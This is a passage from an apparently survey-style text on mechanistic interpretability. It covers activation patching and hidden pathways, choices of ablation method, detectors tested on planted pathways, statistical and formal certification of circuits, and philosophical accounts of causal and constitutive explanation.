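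Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained directions on single pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction trained on one pair can succeed by forcing the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect-object task and got almost the same measurements, with 70% of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is meant to show. A hidden pathway does not refute an explanation meant only to predict the results of the chosen interventions. But if the explanation is meant to locate a variable that the network uses on ordinary inputs, success through a normally dormant pathway is not evidence for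 it. The MLP direction fails as an explanation of this second kind, mainly because patching the whole MLP has so little effect.

### What to put in place of a removed component

Ablation raises the same problem, because something has to replace the missing activation. Researchers commonly use zero, the component's average over a set of prompts, or its value on a randomly chosen prompt (resampling). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers a constant chosen to disturb the model's output as little as possible.

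An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a head $B$ outputs 4 on half the prompts and 6 on the others, and the rest of the network computes $Y = 3\,|B - 5|$. The output is always 3, so the difference between 4 and 6 has no effect. A researcher tests a circuit that leaves out $B$:

| Replacement | Value of $B$ | Output | Share of normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 15 | 500% |
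| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Resampled | 4 or 6 | 3 | 100% |
| Optimised constant | 4 or 6 | 3 | 100% |

The mean fails because it lies between two groups of natural values. Resampling always gives a single head a natural value, but resampling several heads independently can produce an unnatural combination of values, like (0.9, 0.9) in the disc example.

In practice, zero is usually the most disruptive replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits needed more components to maintain performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Zeroing even an irrelevant head can disturb later heads that rely on its usual output.

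The choice of ablation method also changes what the circuit is supposed to explain. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, preserves the information that a name is needed, so it tests only how the model selects between names. A circuit found with one method is therefore a poor standard for judging a circuit-finding algorithm that uses the other.

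### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

One remedy is to penalise DAS for producing unnatural activations during training. For each swap, Grant and colleagues collect natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of variable values. They average these into a target $h^*$ and add a penalty for the altered activation $\hat{h}$ being far from it or pointing in a different direction:

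$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^*)$$

In the Alpaca price check, a small weight on this penalty moved the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). The existing prompts contained few suitable targets, so the researchers had to generate new ones.

Grant and colleagues also tested a version that penalises only the coordinates assigned to the algorithm's variables. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% either way. The alignments also worked better on classes absent from training. They caution that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways, and the penalty does not distinguish harmless departures from misleading ones.

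Another remedy is to warn the researcher when a patched activation is far from natural ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library measures the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from natural activations, which adjusts for how much they vary in each direction. It labels a distant patch harmless if it has little effect on the score and misleading if it has a large one. Nadaf calls this only a partial mitigation. A researcher would also expect a large effect from patching the right component, so the rule can raise false alarms.

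### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Methods for detecting interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism are hard to test in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which interventions those are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, create known cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit responds only when activity along a chosen direction exceeds the highest value that activity reaches on any test prompt, so the unit does nothing in ordinary runs. If an intervention gives the intended answer, but the answer flips when the researchers switch off the planted units, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

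They ran about 1.4 million interventions on subject–verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Besides measuring distances at the point of intervention, they tried a detector that looks at later layers. It reruns the altered network while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If LD is the logit difference before this clamping and $\text{LD}_c$ the one after it, the score is

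$$\frac{\max\left(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_c)\right)}{\text{median natural } |\text{LD}|}$$

A high score means the answer depended on unusual activity. A stricter version first moves each layer's activation towards similar natural ones, so it can also detect unusual combinations of ordinary values.

The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks. "Visible" pathways switch on new units or can push existing neurons outside their usual range. "In-range" pathways keep every neuron within its usual range but produce an unusual combination of activations.

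| Detector | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test for harmful departures | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

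Distance to the nearest natural activation is often worse than guessing at detecting interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism, because these tend to leave activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes do. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations is enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. Keeping altered activations close to natural ones may therefore not reliably exclude hidden pathways.

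Clamping works much better, but it scores high on visible pathways partly because clamping a planted unit to its natural value of zero is nearly the same as switching it off. The in-range pathways are the harder test, and no detector is reliable on them across models. Pooling GPT-2's pronoun results instead of averaging over separate set-ups lowered clamping's scores on visible pathways from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Rerunning one set-up on different hardware cut the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

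The planted pathways also provide a controlled test of Makelov and colleagues' concern. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on visible planted pathways when these were present during training. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, at most 7% did. In another GPT-2 experiment on pronouns, Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers. The share of successes that relied on visible pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

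These experiments do not show how often hidden pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical natural logit difference under clamping. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement with DAS barred from the strongest one or four directions of variation. About 30% of successes in that setting exceeded the threshold, although self-repair in later layers could have inflated that figure. In the models with planted pathways, 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways exceeded the same threshold, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways did. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore almost no evidence about in-range pathways.

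## What can finite experiments and formal proofs establish about a mechanism?

The experiments described so far test a mechanism on a sample of inputs. If swapping a set of heads gives the predicted answer on 91 of 100 prompts, the true success rate could still be below 90%, and trying many sets and reporting the best makes this more likely. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured how often this practice leads to a false claim in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture. They placed the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so no set actually met it. Even so, 38% of the time, a researcher who tested every set on 100 prompts would have claimed that one did. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was 16%.

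A statistical certificate is a rule for when to stop testing and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, often 5%. A formal proof can go further and cover every input in a region, but so far only in small networks.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a researcher claims that swapping a certain set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. Of all the networks that would make the claim false, the hardest to rule out is one with a rate of exactly 90%. A success is 0.94/0.90 = 1.04 times as likely in the real network as in that one, and a failure is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 times as likely. The average logarithm of this ratio is the KL divergence between the two distributions of results:

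$$0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.90} + 0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.10} \approx 0.010 \text{ nats per trial}$$

To keep the error probability at 5%, the researcher needs odds of about 20 to 1, which is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats of evidence. At 0.010 nats per trial, that takes about 300 trials.

He and colleagues generalise this calculation to any claim about a mechanism. They define the information distance as

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a \, \text{KL}\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

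$\theta$ is the actual mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of results from experiment $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of trials the researcher assigns to that experiment. $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials in the best way.

If $D^*$ is zero, every certificate of level $\alpha$ asserts the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however many trials the researcher runs. If it is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

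$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials, which for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$ is again about 300. The proof rests on the fact that a rule which always asserts the claim in one network, but at most 5% of the time in another, must have collected at least $\ln 20$ nats of evidence between them.

The distance can be zero because the available experiments give the same results for two different mechanisms. The counting network from the first section computes $Y = 0 \cdot A + B + C$. Changing this to $Y = A + 0 \cdot B + 0 \cdot C$ leaves the output the same for every picture, because $A$ always equals $B + C$. An experimenter who can only choose pictures and read outputs cannot find out whether $A$ affects the output, but setting $A$ to a new value once would show whether it does.

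When the success rate exceeds the threshold $\tau$ by a small gap $\Delta$, the distance is approximately

$$D^* \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\tau(1 - \tau)}$$

so halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. The table shows this in simulated audits of a small network, where the claim was that at least one of 42 sets of units succeeds more than 90% of the time.

| Best set's lead over the threshold | Lower bound on trials | Median trials used |
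|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.25 percentage points | 85,600 | 328,000 |

The audits require about four times the lower bound. He et al. prove that a certificate can reach the bound, but only in the limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero. At $\alpha = 5\%$, an audit requires more because the auditor doesn't know in advance which set is best or how good it is.

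### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. Each network read the sequence one item at a time and carried the values of six hidden units forward from one item to the next. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find each network's circuit, the researchers had it read a base string and a donor string separately. They then replaced the values of some hidden units after the base string with the same units' values after the donor string, and had the network continue with a common ending. The swap succeeded if the network gave the right answer for the donor string followed by that ending. There were only 64 possible sets of units and 512 combinations of strings, so they could compute every success rate exactly. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in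 ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Equal accuracy therefore does not determine the size of the circuit. But a difference in size can be less significant than it sounds, because the measured size depends on a threshold. Between two saved versions of a network from one training run, the score of the best three-unit set rose past the 90% threshold, so the circuit size fell from four to three while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

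The same happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Its best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time, so its circuit size is three at a threshold of 90% and four at 95%. Certifying that three heads suffice took a median of about 94,000 interventions because 90.5% is so close to the 90% threshold. In another of the six models, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and certifying that pair took 391 interventions.

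Finding three heads here is compatible with the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, because the two tests differ. In this test, the base and donor prompts differ only in which name occurs twice, and every other head keeps working normally. The test therefore finds heads that carry this one piece of information at the last token, and it doesn't require them to perform the task alone.

### Auditing claims in larger models

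For models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, nobody can tabulate every set of heads. He and colleagues instead ran audits on seven such models, using the indirect-object task, questions about capital cities and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they

1. searched for small sets of heads that looked promising;
2. estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot experiment;
3. recorded the claims they would test, the candidate sets and the predicted number of trials;
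4. ran each certificate on newly drawn pairs of prompts until it asserted the claim or the budget ran out.

Of 223 claims, 220 ended in a certificate, after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell inside the predicted 80% range for 89% of them, and every certified set met its threshold again on separate prompts. The claims were not a random sample, because each had to pass the pilot and be predicted to need a manageable number of interventions. The 220 successes therefore show that a pilot can forecast an audit, but not that 99% of circuit claims are true.

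Searching through many sets normally makes a false discovery more likely. The certificates prevent this by counting evidence for a set only from trials run after the search proposed it, and by giving the $j$-th proposal a weight of $1/(j(j+1))$. The tenth proposal has a weight of 1/110, so it needs an extra $\ln 110 \approx 4.7$ nats of evidence. Weighting all possible sets equally would require an extra 60 nats, since there are up to $10^{26}$ of them.

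All of these claims have the form "at most $k$ heads suffice", which one successful set can establish. To show that $k$ is the minimum, an auditor has to rule out every smaller set. This took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 330,000 for all the pairs. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower bounds matched, which gave an exact circuit size. Three Qwen2.5 models recall capital cities with almost perfect accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger models each need exactly three.

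### Checking the results while the tests run

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Checking after every test and stopping as soon as the result looks good gives her many chances to be misled, so the total error rate can far exceed 5%. A method is anytime-valid if its guarantee holds at every sample size simultaneously, which lets the researcher check as often as she likes and stop at any point. The certificates from He and colleagues are anytime-valid, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides anytime-valid confidence intervals for patching effects and interchange-intervention accuracy.

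The method can be understood as betting. To test whether a score's true average is $m$, the researcher starts with 1 unit of money and bets against $m$ before every test. After $n$ tests with scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$ between 0 and 1, she has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \left(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\right)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is her stake, which she sets using earlier results only. If the true average is $m$, the bets are fair and her expected wealth stays at 1. The probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. She therefore rules out every value of $m$ against which she has reached 20, and the values that remain form the interval.

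For example, suppose she tests $m = 0.9$ at the largest stake the paper allows, 0.5, and every score is 1. Each test multiplies her money by 1.05, so she needs 62 perfect scores in a row to reach 20. The fastest certification in the paper's experiments took 64 tests, for a pruned image classifier with an estimated fidelity of 0.99.

A simpler anytime-valid method divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes, but its intervals are much wider. After 2,000 tests, an ordinary fixed-size interval based on the same inequality extends 0.03 on either side of the estimate, and the simple anytime version extends 0.07. In patching experiments on GPT-2 small, the betting version extended only 0.005, because the scores varied little. The betting version took 102 tests to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the indirect-object behaviour on average, while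 the simpler method took 1,875. The score caps recovery at 100%, so the average does not show whether some patches overshoot.

Researchers also want to choose tests as they go, for example by concentrating on cases where an explanation has started to fail. This biases a simple average. Suppose an explanation is always right on easy swaps, which make up 90% of the intended tests, and right half the time on hard ones, so its fidelity is 95%. If the researcher raises the share of hard swaps from 10% to 37%, the simple average falls to about 82%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* corrects this by weighting each result:

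$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the test under the intended distribution}}{\text{probability with which the researcher chose it}}$$

Easy swaps then have a weight of 0.90/0.63 = 1.43 and hard ones 0.10/0.37 = 0.27, which brings the average back to 95%. The guarantee requires the researcher to fix these probabilities before seeing the test's result. To keep any weight from becoming very large, she also has to draw a fixed share of the tests from the intended distribution.

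Adaptive testing is better for finding failures than for certifying a good explanation. For the pruned classifier, it raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131.

The intended distribution is part of the claim. The classifier's fidelity is 0.99 when each of its 256 remaining units has a 10% chance of being swapped, but an estimated 0.69 when the chance is 50%.

Certificates of this kind guard only against sampling error. The paper says that it addresses estimation and not identification, the question of whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. Sutter and colleagues' false alignments for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1 gave the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. If that is their true success rate, fewer than 100 trials might be enough to certify that it exceeds 90%.

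### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

A circuit can also depend on the examples used to find it. Replacing a few pictures of crocodiles with other pictures of crocodiles may produce a different "crocodile circuit". Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, find the components whose place in a circuit does not depend on a few examples. Their method works with any algorithm for finding circuits:

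1. Make 1,000 random subsamples of the examples, deleting each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the algorithm on every subsample and record how often it selects each component.
3. Keep a component if the selection probability is above a threshold $\tau$ and exclude it if the probability is below $1 - \tau$. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the certified circuit.

The decisions hold for any set of examples that differs from the original by at most $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

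$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. For images, Anani and colleagues use $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 = 1.17$, so the guarantee covers one change.

The formula holds because a changed example cannot affect a subsample that omits it. 60% of the subsamples omit any given example, so changing one example can alter a component's selection probability by at most 40 percentage points. A component that starts above 95% therefore stays above 55%, and most subsamples still select it. Only 36% of the subsamples omit both of two changed examples, so two changes could lower the probability from 95% to 31%.

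The calculation guarantees that the majority vote stays the same when the examples change. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the rule gives the same verdict, which does not follow. Suppose an algorithm selects a component unless its subsample contains one particular picture. If the picture is not in the dataset, the algorithm selects the component every time, so the rule keeps it. If the picture is added, the algorithm might select the component in only 60% of subsamples. The majority vote is unchanged, but the rule now abstains.

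Certification made circuits smaller. On the indirect-object task, circuits found by attribution patching with averaged gradients needed 30% of GPT-2 small's connections to reach 100% accuracy, while certified circuits needed 13%. Because the results of repeated steps were cached, running the algorithm on 1,000 subsamples took only about 2.4 times as long as running it once.

The results on images are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. In the classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the whole network. On a set of unusually difficult pictures, certified circuits scored 94% and the whole network 7%. These scores measure how strongly a circuit favours its class and do not show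 that it is faithful to the network.

Larger radii require very small subsamples. The largest reported radius is 59, which by the formula requires deleting about 99% of the examples for each subsample. Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, since an algorithm that ignored the examples and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable.

### Bounding a component's influence on every input

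A circuit certified to work more than 90% of the time can still fail on nearly 10% of prompts, and those failures may have something in common. To rule out failures, a researcher needs a bound that holds for every input in some region. The simplest way to get one is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers.

Take a network with two inputs, where $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4:

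$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$

$$Y = \max(0, 2h_2 - 0.5h_1)$$

How much can ablating $h_1$ change the output?

- The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and at most 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so $h_1$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Setting $h_1$ to zero removes $0.5h_1$ from the last calculation, which is at most 0.25.
- Taking the maximum with zero never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.25.

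This holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. It also implies that patching $h_1$ with its value on any other input in the region changes $h_1$ by at most 0.4 and the output by at most 0.2. The earlier bound on the interaction term, which used the largest curvature between two runs, is also a worst-case limit.

The bound is looser if we first find the range of each output and then compare the ranges, because this ignores the fact that both outputs come from the same input. The normal output lies between 0.15 and 1.15, and the output without $h_1$ lies between 0.4 and 1.2. From these ranges alone, we can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 1.2 − 0.15 = 1.05, which is over four times the bound above.

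### Verifying a circuit over continuous ranges

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep this information by joining the network and the circuit into one larger network. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a region makes a network's output break a stated condition. Let $f_N(x)$ be the network's output and $f_C(x; a)$ the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit is fixed at values $a$. They prove two kinds of guarantee.

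**Changes to the input.** For every input $x$ in a region around the chosen examples,

$$\|f_C(x; a) - f_N(x)\| \le \delta$$

To check this, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and connect both to the same input. They then use the verifier to try to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$.

**Changes to the patched values.** Here the circuit's input is a fixed example $x_j$, and the condition must hold for every combination of values $a$ that the outside components take on inputs in a region. The network and the copied circuit have separate inputs. The network's input ranges over the region, and the activations of its outside components feed into the copy. The proof covers every patch from the region, so the researcher doesn't have to choose zero, an average or a sample as the patch.

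The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn, leaving it out only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. The experiments used image classifiers like those used in verification competitions. The table gives average circuit sizes and running times. The last column gives the share of circuits that met the input guarantee when the same search checked only sampled inputs.

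| Images | Components | Input guarantee | Patching guarantee | Sampling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | Filters | 19 in 50 min | 66 in 90 min | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Filters | 30 in 17 min | 34 in 48 min | 27.6% |
| MNIST (digits) | Neurons | 16 in 10 min | 17 in 12 min | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | Filters | 7 in 3 min | 5 in 3 min | 9.5% |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit and produced slightly smaller circuits, but most of them exceeded the tolerance $\delta$ somewhere in the region despite passing on the sampled inputs. This is good evidence that a circuit can pass on samples and still fail on nearby inputs. It doesn't show how serious those failures are, since exceeding $\delta$ need not change the classifier's answer.

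The verifier can also help prove that a circuit is small, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network should output $x_2$. Three of its units hold $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them with exclusive or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one unit breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that works, so a search that removes one component at a time would stop before finding it.

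They prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. One sufficient condition is that the circuit satisfies both guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from the patching region is an activation that some input in that region produces. The last requirement is demanding, and the disc in the previous section fails it because combining two of its points can give a point outside the disc.

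Blocking sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be left out of a valid circuit, give a lower limit on circuit size. Every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so it needs at least as many components as the smallest set that includes one or more from every group. In some runs, the circuit found was exactly that size, which proves that no smaller valid circuit exists.

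### Compact proofs and the limits of scaling

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of how a network works to shorten proofs about its accuracy. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. One can prove how accurate such a model is by running it on every input, but four numbers from 0 to 63 give 16.8 million possible inputs. A researcher who understands how the model finds the largest number can cover many inputs with a single argument. Such a compact proof takes less computation but usually guarantees a lower accuracy than the model has.

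This gives a way to judge an explanation. A faithful one should allow a short proof of a bound close to the model's true accuracy, and Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. Their main difficulty was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. A proof has to assume the worst case for this part at each step, and these worst-case errors add up even if the actual errors would mostly cancel.

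Verification has a similar problem. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, every unit stayed above zero across the region, so each maximum was easy to handle. In a wider region, some units would be zero on some inputs and positive on others. An exact verifier may have to examine both cases for each such unit, or about a million combinations for 20 units and $10^{30}$ for 100. Faster verifiers replace the cases with approximate bounds, which tend to become looser with every layer. A looser bound can fail to prove a true claim, and the search then keeps components that it could have removed.

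The number of checks also grows with the size of the network. With 1,000 components, trying to remove each one once takes about 1,000 checks, and repeating this until no single component can be removed could take up to about a million. A binary search takes around ten, but it guarantees only that the final circuit contains at least one component it cannot do without.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are limited for state-of-the-art models, but they expect verifiers to improve. Language models pose a further difficulty because text does not vary continuously. Most points in a region around a prompt's token vectors represent no text, and the region may exclude a paraphrase that uses different words. Even a complete proof over such a region could therefore establish little about how the circuit behaves on other prompts with the same meaning.

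## Should explanations have to meet causal standards?

Some researchers want every explanation to meet explicit causal standards, while others would judge a method by what people can do with it. Certificates and proofs can show how well a causal claim holds, but they can't settle whether research on neural networks has to make causal claims at all.

An invented case helps compare these positions. A language model answers 1,000 arithmetic questions, 100 of which contain a very long number. It gets 90 of those 100 wrong, and 10 of the other 900. One direction in its activations records whether a question contains a very long number, but later layers don't use this direction, so setting it to any value leaves every answer unchanged. A probe on the direction flags the 100 questions with a very long number, and so catches 90 of the model's 100 errors. The direction therefore predicts errors well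 but has no causal role in them.

### What counts as an intervention?

The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version of interventionism, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Interventions are difficult to define because an experimenter can set X and find that Y varies with it, even though X doesn't cause Y. For example, a barometer's reading predicts storms without causing them, and it will still predict them if an experimenter always sets the dial by hand to match the air pressure. Similarly, patients who take a useless drug may recover faster because of the placebo effect.

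The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that exclude such cases. An intervention on X, with respect to Y, must

1. take full control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it;
2. affect Y only through X, if at all, which rules out the placebo;
3. have no cause of its own that affects Y by a route avoiding X, which rules out the experimenter who checks the pressure;
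4. leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those that X itself affects on the way to Y.

Overwriting one neuron meets all four conditions with respect to the network's output. The conditions are harder to meet when X is a concept. The swap behind the parasite feature fails the second condition as an intervention on gender, because it also directly changed the coordinate that controls the verb.

A causal effect also depends on the background circumstances $B$:

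$$\text{effect} = Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

Noising and denoising, for example, measure this difference against different backgrounds.

By these standards, the probe's direction predicts errors without causing them, as a barometer predicts storms. The model errs on 90% of the questions that activate the direction, but if an experimenter activated it on all 1,000 questions, the error rate would stay at 10%. The long numbers affect both the direction and the answers, just as air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather.

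### Mechanisms and their parts

Knowing that X affects Y does not show how several causes work together. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver addressed this in 2000 by defining a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting state to an end state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a more minimal definition that many philosophers now share. It requires only that the organised activities and interactions of the parts be responsible for the phenomenon. It leaves out regularity because some mechanisms work only once.

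What belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon, which is why zero and mean ablation can give different indirect-object circuits.

"Responsible for" is also ambiguous. A mechanism can cause a later outcome, as attention heads cause a logit to rise, or it can underlie what a whole system is doing, as muscle contraction underlies the heart's pumping. Philosophers call the second kind of explanation constitutive. A researcher makes a constitutive claim when they say that a circuit *is* the way a model identifies the indirect object.

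Craver's test for such claims is mutual manipulability. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) summarise it, a part's activity helps constitute a phenomenon if intervening on the part would change the phenomenon and intervening on the phenomenon would change the part. Neuroscientists test the first condition by stimulating a brain area and watching behaviour, and the second by giving someone a task and recording the area's activity. In a network, the corresponding experiments are ablating a head and changing the prompt. The probe's direction is not part of the mechanism behind the errors, because changing the direction does not change the errors.

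### Intervening on a whole and its parts

The problem with this test is that changing a whole always changes at least one of its parts. Suppose a behaviour $B$ consists in the activity of two heads, so that $B = H_1 + H_2$ by definition. An experimenter can raise $B$ only by raising $H_1$, $H_2$ or both. A proper intervention on $B$ with respect to $H_1$ would have to change $H_1$ through $B$, but $B$ does not cause $H_1$. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it also changes things outside the intended causal path.

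In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue that under Woodward's conditions, either no part ever passes Craver's test, so nothing constitutes anything, or constitution is a form of causation, which Craver did not want. If the conditions are relaxed for wholes and parts, no experiment provides direct evidence of constitution. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* explains why. If every intervention changes the whole and the part through a common cause, the results don't show whether the part helps constitute the whole.

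The same problem arises for circuits. The obvious way to manipulate "identifying the indirect object" as a whole is to change the names in the prompt. This alters activations throughout the network, including any that, like unit A in the counting network, have no effect on the answer. A change in a head's activations is therefore poor evidence that the head belongs to the circuit.

In reply, *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) separates what constitutive relevance is from how scientists find it. The authors say constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, roughly meaning that a component belongs to a mechanism if it lies on a causal path from the mechanism's input to its output. Scientists establish this by matching experiments on the whole with experiments on the parts.

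Their account suits neural networks well, because the prompt, the attention head and the output are separate variables. Activation patching tests betweenness in one step by showing whether a difference between two prompts reaches the output through a given component. Such tests support the claim that certain heads carry the effect of a repeated name to the answer, but not that those heads fully explain how the model does the task, since each head can pass the test even if the set is incomplete.

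### Definitions and targets

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build causal standards into the definition of the field. For them, a mechanistic explanation has to be

- **model-level**, which means that it concerns the network itself and not a larger system with tools or special prompting;
- **ontic**, which means that it refers to things that exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
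- **causal-mechanistic**, which means that it follows the causes step by step without gaps, instead of citing a correlation, a purpose or a general law;
- **falsifiable**, which means that it makes predictions a test could prove wrong.

Causal standards also require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, whereas circuit faithfulness compares only outputs.

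The probe falls short of this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and inserting the information into another run can make the network respond as if that run's input had the property. The probe's direction meets only the first. The probe provides what they call a statistically relevant explanation, like explaining ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature. They say such work is not mechanistic interpretability, though they don't call it useless.

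A weaker point is their belief that each trained network contains a single ideal explanation for researchers to extract. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism while having its own mechanism of ion channels. Which level matters depends on the researcher's goal. This is a good reason not to insist on one set of parts, but conflicting claims about the same parts, such as the ten alignments for the carried 1, still cannot all be right.

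Joshi and colleagues apply their standard to the claim instead of the type of explanation. They want authors to specify

- the **estimand**, which is the exact quantity they are trying to measure;
- the **intervention class**, which is the set of changes to the network that the claim covers;
- the **equivalence class**, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.

They illustrate an equivalence class with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look the same and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Suppose that adding a certain vector to a model's activations makes it refuse more requests. The estimand is the change in the refusal rate, and the intervention class is adding multiples of the vector at that layer. The equivalence class includes the hypothesis that the vector is the model's own variable for refusal and the hypothesis that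 it mixes refusal with other concepts.

How small the equivalence class needs to be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation in which a flat boundary still separates the two groups. Steering needs the right subspace, and editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinates. The arithmetic probe can therefore meet their standard if the claim is only that errors on questions like those tested are predictable from that layer.

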